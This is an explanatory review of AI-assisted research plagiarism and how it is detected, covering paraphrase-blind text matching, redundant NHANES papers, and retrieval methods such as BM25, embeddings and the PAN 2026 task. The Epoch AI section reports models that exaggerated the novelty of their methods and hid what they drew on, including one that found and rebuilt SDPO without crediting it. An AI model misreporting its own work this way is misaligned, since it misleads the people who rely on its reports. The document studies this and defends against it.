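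Models that answer without first reasoning through a problem tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper, while reasoning models proposed a wider range. Gupta and Pruthi noticed a similar narrowness in proposals from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older, non-reasoning model. Within each topic, the embeddings of AI-generated titles were on average about three-quarters as spread out as those of human-written papers' titles.

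A varied set of ideas could still be unoriginal, because each idea could restate a different paper. Bao and colleagues did not search the literature for sources, so their results can't be used to revise the 24% figure. They found that scientists were more willing to adopt AI ideas that resembled their own, even though the scientists rated those ideas as less novel. If scientists also prefer ideas that resemble other people's work, those who choose among many AI suggestions may favour the ones closest to what their field already knows.

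### Resemblance between published papers

Mossel considers automated plagiarism widespread in the theoretical disciplines, but supports this with an argument about how models work rather than a count. Later in the year, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) measured a related quantity in *More of the same?*, namely how much of a published paper's text closely resembles recent work by other people.

They used CORE, a large collection of open-access research, and chose eight fields, including astrophysics, machine learning, medicine and psychology. For each field and each year from 2015 to 2025, they compared 300 papers with 3,000 from the preceding five years. The fixed number matters because the literature keeps growing, so comparing each paper with everything available would have given later papers more chances to resemble an earlier one.

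A program divided the papers into overlapping passages of 160 words and computed an embedding for each. It counted two passages as a match only if they met several conditions, of which the main ones were:

- Their embeddings were very close, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.84. This measure compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and 1 means that they point the same way.
- They shared at least six distinctive terms, and these made up at least a tenth of the terms in whichever passage had fewer.
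- They had no run of five consecutive words in common.
- Their papers had no author in common and weren't versions of the same work.

These conditions exclude verbatim copying and most duplicate submissions. They also exclude the most thorough rewording, such as the paraphrased image-filtering passage, which shares no distinctive terms with its source. The program is best at finding passages that keep a source's technical vocabulary but change the sentences around it.

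Between 2015 and 2020, matching passages made up a steady 0.43% of the average paper's text. By 2025 the share had roughly tripled to 1.34%. A quarter of the 2025 papers contained at least one match. In those papers, matches covered about 5% of the text on average, so the typical case is a matching passage or two rather than a whole paper.

Few of the matched papers cited the work they resembled. Doron-Arad and Mossel searched several citation databases and found a citation in only 5.3% of the matched pairs. Checking 176 pairs by hand gave an estimate of 6.7%. The number of matched pairs rose from 290 in 2015 to 1,310 in 2025, while the number with a citation rose only from 27 to 36.

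This result comes closest to uncredited reuse, but many of these passages may not have needed a citation. For example, two papers on climate change might explain in similar terms why warmer air holds more moisture, without either needing to cite the other.

To compare ideas more directly, Doron-Arad and Mossel had one language model summarise the main point of each passage in at most 20 words. A second model was given only the summaries and classified whether the two points were the same. Of 9,943 matches with scientific content, it classified 614 as the same idea. Of these, 155 were from the six years to 2020 and 459 from the next five, including 139 from 2025. The 2025 sample contained 2,400 papers, so at most 6% of them had such a match. These matches can include common knowledge, and a short summary can omit a difference that matters to specialists.

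The increase looks real, since it appeared in all eight fields and persisted when the researchers removed passages about technical methods. In Europe PMC, a separate database of mostly biomedical research, the share rose from 1.56% to 2.97% across three fields. Preprints in language processing and machine learning followed the same trend at a lower level, from about 0.12% to 0.34%, although the researchers compared each of these papers with a growing pool of earlier work. When they compared bioinformatics papers with older papers on climate change, they found almost no matches, as expected.

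The accuracy tests are less convincing because the researchers altered the test passages by rearranging blocks of words, which is much simpler than having a language model rewrite them. Of the artificial pairs the program matched, 99.6% were correct, and it found 81% of the altered passages.

Language models may have accelerated the increase, but they are unlikely to have started it, because it began around 2021 and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Doron-Arad and Mossel say much the same, and add that similarity alone does not imply misconduct. An author who asks a model to polish a paragraph may get back the standard phrases of the field, which would make the paragraph resemble other papers even if the author copied nothing from them. Formulaic papers, such as the growing number that apply the same analysis to public health data, could also resemble each other without copying.

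### What current models reuse, and what they discover

When researchers run a model themselves, they can read its working and sometimes see where an idea came from. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such an experiment at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The group asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a technique for improving a trained language model. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The standard for comparison was SDPO, a technique recently published by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

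The better of the two achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training. Both wrote detailed reports that exaggerated how new their methods were. They barely acknowledged existing work, even when their own reasoning showed they had based a method on it.

Epoch AI later gave the task to GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. It achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It had searched the code it was given for "SDPO", but its report didn't mention SDPO or any other existing method as a basis. Owen and Bye conclude that its score came mostly from memorisation.

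Gupta and Pruthi's experts had to infer copying from resemblance, whereas here the record of the model's work refers to the source. But a few runs on a single task aren't enough to estimate how often models copy. The task also required a novel technique, which may have made the models less likely to mention old ones.

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported on a broader test based on its own staff's work. None of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees, as Hong (2026) explains in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. This criticism concerns the quality of their research and doesn't measure how often they failed to give credit. The test is also small: an earlier round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In that round, models could suggest promising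 research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

Current models have also produced new results. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that the model helped solve long-open mathematical problems. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's model solved two open problems in theoretical physics. AI has also solved the unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946 and concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart.

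A language model's solution to a famous problem is strong evidence of originality, because specialists would almost certainly have known about an earlier one. The evidence is weaker for obscure problems, where earlier solutions can be overlooked, as happened with some Erdős problems. But the famous cases show that language models can do more than restate what they have read.

These discoveries are compatible with Epoch AI's criticism because the tasks are different. Someone had already posed the mathematical problems, and a proof either works or doesn't, so restating old work won't solve an open problem. But in Epoch AI's research tasks, a reworded version of a known method can pass for an answer until somebody recognises it.

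Work in political science suggests a similar divide. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Gupta and Pruthi's experts judged documents in which a model had chosen both the idea and the method, so their 24% figure shouldn't be applied to a paper whose author asked a model to prove a particular theorem. Such a paper could still use someone else's argument without credit, as several otherwise correct solutions in First Proof did.

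## Why text-matching software misses reworded work

Gupta and Pruthi's experts gave the top plagiarism score to AI-generated documents that had already passed automated plagiarism checks, which usually rely on text matching. Rewording a whole paper by hand is slow, so people who copied tended to leave much of the original wording in place, but a language model can replace it in minutes.

The best-known products all come from one company. According to *How do oncology journals approach plagiarism?* (2025), it markets Turnitin to universities, iThenticate to authors and the iThenticate-based Crossref Similarity Check to publishers. Of the 241 cancer journals in that review, 207 state on their websites that they use similarity software or some other check.

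### From a paper to a similarity score

Products differ in their settings, but the process is roughly as follows:

1. **Normalise the text.** The program ignores capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces, so that trivial changes don't hide a match. Turnitin also removes common words such as "and" and "the", as Hanson explains in *How to bring deeper meaning to the Similarity Score*, a post on the company's blog.
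2. **Cut it into overlapping sequences.** With sequences of three words, "we then delete every image" becomes "we then delete", "then delete every" and "delete every image".
3. **Store fingerprints.** A fixed formula turns each sequence into a number, called a *hash*. The program keeps some of these numbers as the document's fingerprints.
4. **Look up matches.** The program searches its database for the same numbers. Hanson puts Turnitin's collection at 180 million journal articles, 70 billion web pages and 1.2 billion student papers.
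5. **Exclude legitimate matches.** An editor can leave out the reference list, quotations and very short matches.
6. **Report a similarity score.** Crossref's *Understanding your Similarity Report* gives the formula, which is the number of matching words divided by the total number of words. A 5,000-word paper with 700 matching words scores 14%.

Storing a number for every sequence would produce an index much larger than the documents. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, describe a way to store fewer numbers without missing long matches. They slide a window along the list of numbers and keep the smallest in each window as a fingerprint. In their example, a text of 21 letters yields 17 five-letter sequences, and windows of four numbers reduce these to five fingerprints. Any string of eight or more letters that two documents share then always produces a shared fingerprint,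 while strings shorter than five letters never do. Turnitin may select its fingerprints differently.

The guarantee covers only exact copies. If one word in a sequence changes, the formula gives an unrelated number, so the search can't distinguish a near match from no match. An embedding, by contrast, usually changes only slightly when a synonym replaces a word.

Text matching also fails if the source isn't in the database. In tests described in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), Turnitin reported a 98.7% match for unaltered passages from Wikipedia but only 5.4% for unaltered passages from theses, presumably because its database included few of the theses.

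### One sentence and two rewrites

The image-recognition paper imagined earlier contains this sentence:

> We then delete every image on which the two copies disagree and train a third network on the images that remain.

A light edit changes two words, "delete" and "third":

> We then remove every image on which the two copies disagree and train a new network on the images that remain.

A full paraphrase keeps only the content:

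> It drops any example with conflicting predictions, and a fresh model learns from the rest.

A common measure of shared wording is the *Jaccard overlap*, the number of sequences two texts share divided by the number of distinct sequences in both texts combined. The original and the light edit each have 19 three-word sequences and share 13, so together they have 19 + 19 − 13 = 25 distinct ones.

| Compared with the original | Three-word sequences | Shared | Distinct in both texts | Jaccard overlap |
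|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 19 | 19 | 19 | 1.00 |
| Light edit | 19 | 13 | 25 | 0.52 |
| Full paraphrase | 13 | 0 | 32 | 0.00 |

Changing two words out of 21 nearly halves the overlap, because each change breaks three of the three-word sequences. Changing every third word would reduce the overlap to zero, even though two-thirds of the words would stay the same. Longer sequences break even more easily, so with five-word sequences the same two changes reduce the overlap to 0.36.

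A similarity score is less sensitive to small edits because it counts words. In the light edit, 17 of the 21 words belong to a shared three-word sequence, so a program that counted them all would report 81%. But editors can set a minimum length for matches, and Turnitin's *Overview of the Similarity Report* uses 12 words as an example. The longest unchanged run in the light edit is 11 words, so with that setting, a program that counted only unbroken runs would score the light edit the same as the full paraphrase.

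Most paraphrases keep more of the source's wording than this one. In an experiment in *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), GPT-5.4 was told to reword 400 sentences from a set of 10,000 web documents, changing the vocabulary but keeping the exact meaning. A search for exact four-word sequences still ranked the right document first 65.5% of the time. Finding the source is much easier among 10,000 documents than among millions, where many documents share ordinary four-word phrases. A few four-word matches would also add little to a similarity score, and a minimum-length setting would remove them. Text-matching software can therefore miss a reworded paper even when some of the source's wording survives.

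### The total and the largest match

An iThenticate report gives the total share of a paper that matches other sources and the share that matches each source. Editors look at both because very different papers can have the same total. Meddings (2011), then a product manager at Crossref, points out in *CrossCheck Plagiarism Screening* that a score of 30% could come from one long match or many small ones, the largest only 4% or 5%. One long match suggests copying or an earlier version of the same paper. Many small matches often come from standard phrases, though Meddings warns that six matches of 5% could be as serious as one of 30%.

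Springer Nature's guide for editors, *Using Crossref Similarity Check* (2018), gives more weight to matches with individual sources than to the total. For a paper of about 5,000 words, it treats a 1–5% match with one source as generally harmless, and recommends a quick look above 10% and a careful check above 20%. *Self-Plagiarism and Redundant Publications* (2025) says a total match of 15–20% might warrant closer examination, though some journals use 10%.

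A paper that takes a little from each of many sources can stay below limits on both the total match and the largest match with a single source. If an author copies 100 words from each of seven papers into a 5,000-word manuscript, the total is 14% and the largest match is 2%. Since February 2026, iThenticate has been able to email editors when either number passes a limit they have chosen, according to Turnitin's *iThenticate Product Updates* (2026), but limits of 15% and 5% would produce no alert here. If a language model had also merged and reworded the seven papers, both numbers would probably be lower still.

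The list of sources can also understate a match. Meddings gives the example of a paper listed as a 20% match to source A and a 5% match to source B. The true overlap with B is 15%, but two-thirds of that text also matches A, and the list counts each passage toward only one source. An editor has to open a different view to see the full overlap with B.

Lower limits would catch more copying but also flag more honest papers. Authors describe common methods in similar words, and review articles naturally overlap with the work they discuss. Meddings notes that iThenticate's filters may also fail to exclude the references if their heading isn't on its own line, or a quotation if the author forgot a quotation mark. Crossref therefore advises journals not to reject papers automatically above any particular score.

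### Rewording tools before and after ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, people who wanted to disguise copied text often used *spinners*, programs that swap words for synonyms with little regard for context. Spinners replace technical terms too, so some published papers have "counterfeit consciousness" where their sources had "artificial intelligence". Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov drew attention to these *tortured phrases* in 2021. The phrases are useful evidence because a researcher in the field would be unlikely to write them.

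Spinners also left plenty of matching text. In the tests that included Wikipedia and theses, Turnitin matched an average of 31% of the text from SpinBot and 50% or 74% of the text from SpinnerChief, depending on SpinnerChief's settings. PlagScan, a competing product, matched much less. Even Turnitin could miss a short borrowing, because its score covers the whole document. If a tenth of a paper came from SpinBot and matched at 31%, that tenth would add only about 3 percentage points to the total.

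Early versions of ChatGPT were not much better at hiding a source. In *The Ability of ChatGPT in Paraphrasing Texts and Reducing Plagiarism* (2024), Hassanipour, Nayak and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword three extracts from one of their own medical papers. iThenticate reported an average match of 45% across 90 rewordings, well above the 25% the researchers considered acceptable. Rewording the output a second time lowered the average only from 48% to 42%. Asking the model to reduce plagiarism made no significant difference.

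Language models generate words that fit the context, so they seldom produce tortured phrases. Newer models also seem to leave less matching text, but the evidence comes from only a few manuscripts.

### Redundant papers from one health survey

That evidence is part of a larger study, *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, *BMC Medicine*, 2025). The study examined papers based on NHANES, a US government health and nutrition survey with public data. Many of these papers test whether one factor, such as a diet score, is associated with one disease. An author can produce another such paper by changing the survey years and rewriting the text.

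Maupin and colleagues counted papers as redundant if they examined the same factor and the same disease in the same national population. Papers that differed only slightly in age range or survey years still counted as redundant, but studies of specific groups, such as cancer survivors, did not. The researchers started with 15,597 papers from January 2021 to July 2025, searched the titles for 217 factors and 162 health outcomes, and checked the possible duplicates by hand.

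Of 3,465 papers on the listed topics, 411 (12%) were redundant. Six of them, published within a year, linked the same "oxidative balance score" to chronic kidney disease. The number of redundant papers rose about 17-fold, from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled, from 2,535 to 5,182. In 67 cases, a journal published more than one paper on the same pairing, including 29 cases in *Frontiers in Nutrition*.

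These numbers don't measure plagiarism, because Maupin and colleagues compared topics rather than passages, and two teams can independently ask the same question of public data. The 411 also includes the first paper in each set, which didn't repeat an earlier one. The researchers suspect *paper mills*, businesses that mass-produce manuscripts and sell places on the author list. They concede that they can't distinguish a paper mill's work from that of researchers who used AI to enter an unfamiliar field and didn't know what others had published. They also chose their topics partly from earlier work on suspect NHANES papers, so the 17-fold rise may not apply to health research in general.

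To test whether AI could help such papers pass a plagiarism check, three of the researchers each made a manuscript. They chose topics with many near-identical papers, which should have given the software more chances to find a match. They had language models rewrite published papers with different sentence structures, changed the group of survey participants and altered the numbers to suit. The researchers had to correct the models' errors by hand, and each manuscript took about two hours. In August 2025 they ran all three through iThenticate.

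| Topic of the manuscript | Model | Total score | Largest single match | Total including references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-health score and gum disease | GPT-5 | 26% | 5% | 37% |
| Body roundness and infertility | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| Oxidative balance and kidney disease | GPT-4o | 14% | 2% | 25% |

Maupin and colleagues treated any single match above 5% as a warning sign, so all three manuscripts passed. That limit is their own strict reading of Springer Nature's guide, which recommends action only above 10%. A journal that looks more closely at manuscripts with total similarity above 15% would have examined two of the three, but its editors would have found no single source with a match above 5%.

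The reference lists may have been a better clue than the text. The researchers updated the references only in the infertility manuscript, where including them raised the similarity score by 2 percentage points. In each of the other two manuscripts, including them raised it by 11. Editors normally exclude references because honest papers on the same topic cite many of the same works, but excluding them also hides a list copied whole.

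Three manuscripts are too few to show how often iThenticate misses reworded papers, and Maupin and colleagues don't suggest that theirs would get past a careful editor or reviewer. But a plagiarist needs only one version that passes iThenticate. Because authors can use the software too, a plagiarist can check a paper's score before submitting it and have a model reword it again if it fails.

### What the vendors offer

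Springer Nature's 2018 guide says "iThenticate cannot find paraphrased text." Turnitin's list of new iThenticate features from August 2025 to November 2026 includes none that match a paraphrase to its source.

Turnitin offers a paid add-on that estimates how much of a document AI wrote. In *Publish with confidence using iThenticate*, Turnitin advertises that the add-on also detects AI-generated text that someone has then put through a paraphrasing tool. The add-on doesn't search for a source, though it could easily be mistaken for a way to find disguised copying.

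Turnitin's add-on also no longer shows which AI-generated passages an AI tool has probably paraphrased. Until August 2026, its reports on English text marked those passages in purple and other AI-generated passages in blue. Turnitin now uses blue for both because the signals separating them had become "more difficult to interpret reliably".

By late 2024, Copyleaks advertised on its *Plagiarism Checker* page that it could find three kinds of match with a source: identical text, minor changes such as "he was running" to "he ran", and passages rewritten in different words or sentence structures. According to the page, a scan searches only in the language of the submitted text, so it would miss a paper translated from another language.

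Independent tests of how well current commercial products match AI paraphrases to their sources are hard to find. Those that exist mostly concern Turnitin's products and are at least a year old. They include the three NHANES manuscripts and Gupta and Pruthi's experiment, in which Turnitin also failed. Copyleaks' claim may be true, since researchers have built programs that compare meaning. The *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (2025) reports that the organisers used word overlap only as a baseline alongside such programs. But a journal shouldn't assume that a commercial product works equally well on its own submissions until it has tested the product on papers whose sources it knows.

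Some editors already rely less on the duplication rate. Wu Di, who edits a Chinese science journal, told China Youth Daily in *AI Makes Papers Easier to Write* (2026) that the rate alone is "far from enough" because reworded papers now read more naturally. The journal's staff also check whether references exist and support the text, and ask authors for their original data when something looks wrong.

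### Where text matching still works

Easy rewording doesn't seem to have ended word-for-word copying. Turnitin's *"Responsible" Use of AI in Education is a Range* (2026) reports that 6.16% of student papers submitted since April 2023 had similarity scores above 80%, compared with 6.86% in the three years before ChatGPT. Most of these papers matched other students' work and only about 1% mainly matched publications, so the figures are weak evidence about researchers.

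Text matching can also compare far more papers than any group of readers could. Gienapp, Kircheis and colleagues (2023), in *A large dataset of scientific text reuse in Open-Access publications*, identified 91 million reused passages in 4.2 million papers. The passages range from eight shared words to nearly whole papers and include quotations and standard phrases, so a person still has to decide which ones matter. Text matching often finds duplicate submissions easily if the authors haven't reworded them and the earlier version is in the database.

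Text-matching software can even catch a language model that copies when it is supposed to paraphrase. In *Using GPT-4 to write a scientific review article* (2024), researchers had GPT-4 write text with and without reference papers. iThenticate gave the text written with references a similarity score of 34%, compared with 10% for the text written without them. Much of the difference came from near-verbatim copying of two paragraphs in the references. An author who ran this check before submission could quote and cite the copied passages, or rewrite and cite them. An editor could confirm the copying by comparing each passage with its source.

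## How the source paper is searched for

Text-matching software cannot find a source if the paraphrase breaks up every word sequence taken from it. A search for a reworded source must instead rank every paper in a collection by its resemblance to the suspect paper, so that a person or program can examine the top results. BM25 ranks papers by shared words, and embedding search ranks them by similar meaning. Many recent systems combine the two.

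### Ranking by words

BM25 scores a stored paper by adding up a contribution from each word it shares with the query. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, use a common version of the formula:

> contribution of a word = rarity × 2.2f / (f + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75L))
>
> rarity = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the stored paper, and L is that paper's length divided by the average length. N is the number of papers in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word.

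In a collection of 100,000 papers, a word that occurs in ten of them has a rarity of 9.2, a word in half of them 0.7, and a word in all of them, such as "the", practically zero. Repetition matters less than rarity, since ten occurrences of a word in a paper of average length contribute only about twice as much as one. The formula also gives less weight to occurrences in long papers, because these contain more words of every kind. One occurrence in a paper three times the average length contributes about half as much as one in a paper of average length.

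This weighting suits a search for copied research, because the name of an obscure dataset or instrument can outweigh a dozen ordinary words. But BM25 doesn't match synonyms. If the source has "delete" and the suspect paper has "drop", the pair adds nothing to the score.

### Ranking by meaning

In embedding search, a program computes embeddings for the stored papers in advance. It then computes one for the query and ranks the papers by their cosine similarity to it, so a query containing "delete" can match a paper that uses "drop" instead.

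A single embedding can't hold all the detail of a long paper, so programs often divide papers into chunks. Guo and colleagues use chunks of 768 words, each starting 512 words after the previous one, and give each paper the score of its highest-scoring chunk. Other systems save effort by indexing only titles and abstracts. Tian and Liang (2026) do this in *NoveltyScope* and warn that their search can miss an overlap that appears only in a method section. It would probably miss the case of the hospital team that cleaned its X-ray data with someone else's method, since the two papers' abstracts may not be similar.

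Embedding models trained on general text can do poorly on scientific writing, according to *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026). BM25 doesn't have this problem, because it can match a technical term without information about its meaning.

### Combining the two rankings

A program can't simply add the two scores, because a BM25 score might be 40 while a cosine similarity can't exceed 1. *Reciprocal rank fusion* avoids the problem by ignoring the scores and using only each paper's position in the two lists. Tian and Liang's version gives both lists equal weight:

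> fused score = 1 / (60 + BM25 rank) + 1 / (60 + embedding rank)

Suppose a suspect paper rewords the image-recognition paper. The collection also contains a survey of mislabelled data and an unrelated study that uses the same images.

| Stored paper | BM25 rank | Embedding rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-recognition paper (the source) | 2 | 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.0320 |
| Survey of mislabelled data | 40 | 1 | 1/100 + 1/61 = 0.0264 |
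| Unrelated study of the same images | 1 | 60 | 1/61 + 1/120 = 0.0247 |

The source paper comes first in the combined ranking even though neither method ranked it first. It is the only paper that matches well on both topic and vocabulary, since the survey matches well only on topic and the unrelated study only on vocabulary.

The constant 60 keeps one list from dominating. It makes first place worth less than 2% more than second place, rather than twice as much.

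Fusion can rank the source too low when only one method finds it. If embedding search ranks a paper first and BM25 doesn't list it, its fused score is 1/61, or 0.0164. A paper that comes 50th in both lists scores 0.0182 and ranks above it. This could happen to the source of a very thorough paraphrase, because BM25 would have few shared words to match.

### The novelty check in idea-generation pipelines

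The final filter in Si and colleagues' pipeline is a novelty check, which Gupta and Pruthi describe as follows:

1. A language model reads a proposal and writes a query for Semantic Scholar.
2. The model looks at the results and writes another query. It stops after ten rounds or once it has collected 100 papers.
3. The model scores the papers for relevance and keeps the ten that seem closest to the proposal.
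4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares the proposal with each of the ten papers and decides whether the two are substantially similar. If any paper is, the pipeline discards the proposal.

Other systems use variations on this check. The AI Scientist searches Semantic Scholar ten times, and Chain of Ideas searches three times.

The check removed about 1% of proposals, but passing it did not mean a proposal was original. Gupta and Pruthi's 36 new proposals had all passed, including the seven confirmed as plagiarised. The search might not have found the source paper, or the model might have compared the proposal with the source and judged them different.

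### Which step fails

To tell these possibilities apart, Gupta and Pruthi used the 480 papers that GPT-4o had disguised for them, 40 on each of their twelve topics. They had given GPT-4o each paper's title and abstract and asked it for a research proposal with different terminology and keywords and a new motivation.

One of the papers was about LongRecipe, a method for training language models to handle longer texts. GPT-4o called its version "Contextual Horizons" and changed "impactful token analysis" to "dynamic sequence simulation", but kept the numbers. Both texts describe extending a model's limit from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or word fragments), cutting computation by 85% and finishing in a day on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The novelty check found the original, and Claude gave the identical numbers as one of its reasons for calling the proposal plagiarised.

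Gupta and Pruthi tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in three settings. They gave each model the source paper, let it search Semantic Scholar, or had it rely on its memory.

| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A search of Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only its memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Claude and GPT-4o each missed about 11% of the disguised proposals when given the source paper. When they had to search for it, Claude missed a further 37.5% of the proposals and GPT-4o a further 20.5%. If the models judged equally well in both settings, Claude's search found the source about 58% of the time and GPT-4o's about 77%. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck, and these figures support that conclusion.

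GPT-4o probably scored much better from memory because it had written the disguised proposals itself. Claude's 1.3% is a better estimate of how often a model will recognise another model's disguised work without searching.

The search was less thorough than in the original pipeline, with a limit of five rounds and 50 papers, so a longer search might have done better. The test was easy in other respects, because each proposal had only one source. The 480 papers also came from the pipeline's own literature searches, so Semantic Scholar certainly had them.

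The 89% also needs some caution because every proposal in the test was a disguised copy. A model that called everything plagiarised would have scored 100%, and the test gives no false alarm rate for any of the methods.

Gupta and Pruthi also tried two existing tools, Turnitin and OpenScholar, on 36 of the proposals, three from each topic. Neither tool detected any of them. With only 36 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be as high as about 8%, but even that would be far too low to rely on.

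OpenScholar's failure is more surprising than Turnitin's because OpenScholar searches by meaning. It is a research assistant with 45 million open-access papers and 237 million passage embeddings, which it supplements with keyword and web searches. But its developers didn't design it to detect plagiarism. When Gupta and Pruthi gave it the AI-generated documents whose sources their experts had already found, it suggested only four or five related papers for each and included the true source in only one case.

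Even so, the instructions for those experts recommended OpenScholar as "sometimes quite useful" for finding sources if given a summary of the proposed method. The two findings are compatible because a specialist can translate an invented term into the field's usual language before searching, and follow up a suggestion that is close but not quite right.

### A competition to find the sources

PAN's 2026 task tested only retrieval, on papers with more than one source. Entrants were asked to return up to 1,000 ranked papers for each generated paper (PAN, *Generative Plagiarism Detection 2026*, 2026). *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the test was built and how the entrants did.

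The organisers started with preprints from arXiv, a large open repository, and grouped papers on related topics while excluding near-duplicates. Each group then went through these steps:

1. A language model merged the abstracts of two source papers.
2. The model cut the merged abstract to about a third of its length. Its instructions were to make the result read as one coherent piece and not as a combination of several works.
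3. The model wrote a full paper from the short abstract and both sources, with instructions to paraphrase and not to copy large chunks.
4. To add a third or fourth source, the model merged the generated paper with the next source in the same way.

The final test had 200 generated papers, of which 32 merged two sources, 122 merged three and 46 merged four. Two-thirds of the papers had sources in physics and nearly a third in computer science. The organisers say the collection has 100,000 papers, but Guo and colleagues, who later used the same 200 generated papers, count 86,822.

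One of the two most important measures for the results is *recall at 10*, the share of a paper's true sources that appear in the first ten search results, averaged over all the test papers. If a paper has three sources and two are in the top ten, its recall is two-thirds.

*Normalised discounted cumulative gain*, or nDCG, also rewards a system for putting the most important sources first. The organisers gave later sources a higher relevance score, because the repeated merging dilutes earlier ones. The scores for a three-source paper are 1, 1 and 2, in the order of merging. A source with relevance r at position i in the results adds this amount:

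> (2^r − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

Dividing the sum by the sum for a perfect ranking gives a value between 0 and 1. For a three-source paper, the perfect sum is 3 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 4.13. A system that puts the last-merged source first and misses the other two gets 3 / 4.13 = 0.73, although its recall is only one-third. Most teams' results included a clear group of three-source papers for which they had found only the last source.

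Six teams took part. The table shows the best run from each of three teams, along with the organisers' own baselines.

| System | Recall at 10 | Recall at 100 | nDCG at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team JLP: BM25 and embeddings, one sentence at a time | 0.854 | 0.963 | 0.799 |
| Team ENGsTF: BM25 and embeddings, then a second ranking | 0.671 | 0.840 | 0.642 |
| Team FosuAI: BM25, one paragraph-sized chunk at a time | 0.630 | not reported | 0.626 |
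| Baseline: BM25 on the whole paper | 0.577 | 0.782 | 0.553 |
| Baseline: embeddings alone | 0.445 | 0.726 | 0.391 |
| Baseline: matching numbers | 0.170 | 0.220 | 0.184 |

The generated papers had about three sources each, so Team JLP typically found two or three of them in its top ten, and BM25 found one or two. JLP's recall at 100 is more encouraging, because its first hundred candidates included nearly all the sources and a slower program could then examine them.

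### Why old-fashioned word search did well

BM25 beat embeddings by a wide margin. Greiner-Petter and colleagues point out that papers in physics and computer science are full of specific terms that often remain after heavy paraphrasing. A model that rewrites a study of graphene resonators will probably keep the term "graphene resonator", because any other name would confuse the reader. BM25 would do poorly on a single passage as thoroughly reworded as the filtering example, but a whole paper contains hundreds of sentences, and a few dozen such terms are enough for BM25 to pick out the source.

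The organisers noticed that models also rarely change numbers when they paraphrase, as the LongRecipe example shows, and built a baseline that looks only for matching numbers. It ranked just 17% of sources in its top ten results, so shared numbers work better as supporting evidence than as a search method.

The prompts probably helped BM25 too, because PAN's organisers told their models to paraphrase but didn't tell them to change the terminology, whereas Gupta and Pruthi asked for different keywords. A plagiarist who renamed every component, as in the resonance graph proposal, would remove many of the terms BM25 relies on.

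### Searching one sentence at a time

The best team, JLP, looked up each sentence of a suspect paper in a BM25 index of whole papers and an embedding index of paragraph-sized chunks. It combined the two rankings for each sentence by reciprocal rank fusion, then added up the results across all the sentences, so that stored papers found by many different sentences ranked highest.

JLP used the 200 practice papers it had built to test query length systematically. Single sentences worked better than any longer query tested, including ten-sentence passages and the whole paper. This is probably because a merged paper's overall embedding blends its sources and may not be very close to any of them, while a single sentence about one source's method contains much less unrelated material.

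Guo and colleagues tested this directly by running the same methods on whole papers and on single sentences.

| Method | Recall at 10, whole paper | Recall at 10, by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.519 | 0.604 |
| BGE-M3 embeddings | 0.520 | 0.732 |

Embeddings gained more than twice as much as BM25. The effect was even clearer with Linq, the embedding model in PAN's baseline. The organisers' version, which ranked documents by their overall similarity, had a recall of 0.445. When Guo and colleagues used Linq to compare single sentences with chunks of the stored papers, recall was 0.844, almost the same as the winning team's. The poor baseline result is therefore weak evidence against embeddings in general, since most of the problem seems to have come from using one embedding to represent an entire merged paper.

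Guo and colleagues got the highest recall, 0.904, by adding a second stage. They took the top 1,000 candidates for each suspect paper and measured how much better a language model could predict the suspect paper's words when given each candidate. A true source should improve the predictions more than another paper on the same topic. The recall may be slightly overstated, because they chose the settings using 160 of the 200 papers in the reported results.

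A second ranking doesn't always help. When ENGsTF replaced its combined scores with those of a program that reads the query and candidate together, recall fell from 0.648 to 0.565. Blending the two sets of scores instead raised recall to 0.671.

Searching by sentence is fast enough to be practical in a collection of this size. Guo and colleagues' BM25 search took 2.3 seconds per paper once they had built the index, so checking 10,000 conference submissions would take a little over six hours. Searching a collection of many millions of papers would take longer.

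### Papers that nobody filtered

PAN's main results come from papers that the organisers selected for containing clues to their sources, which a real plagiarist would have no reason to preserve. The organisers' models produced 898 usable papers. After removing the shortest, the organisers used two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score the rest on criteria such as the number of searchable clues and whether the clues came from several sources. They then used GPT-5.4 to choose the final 200, favouring papers whose sources were recoverable but not obvious.

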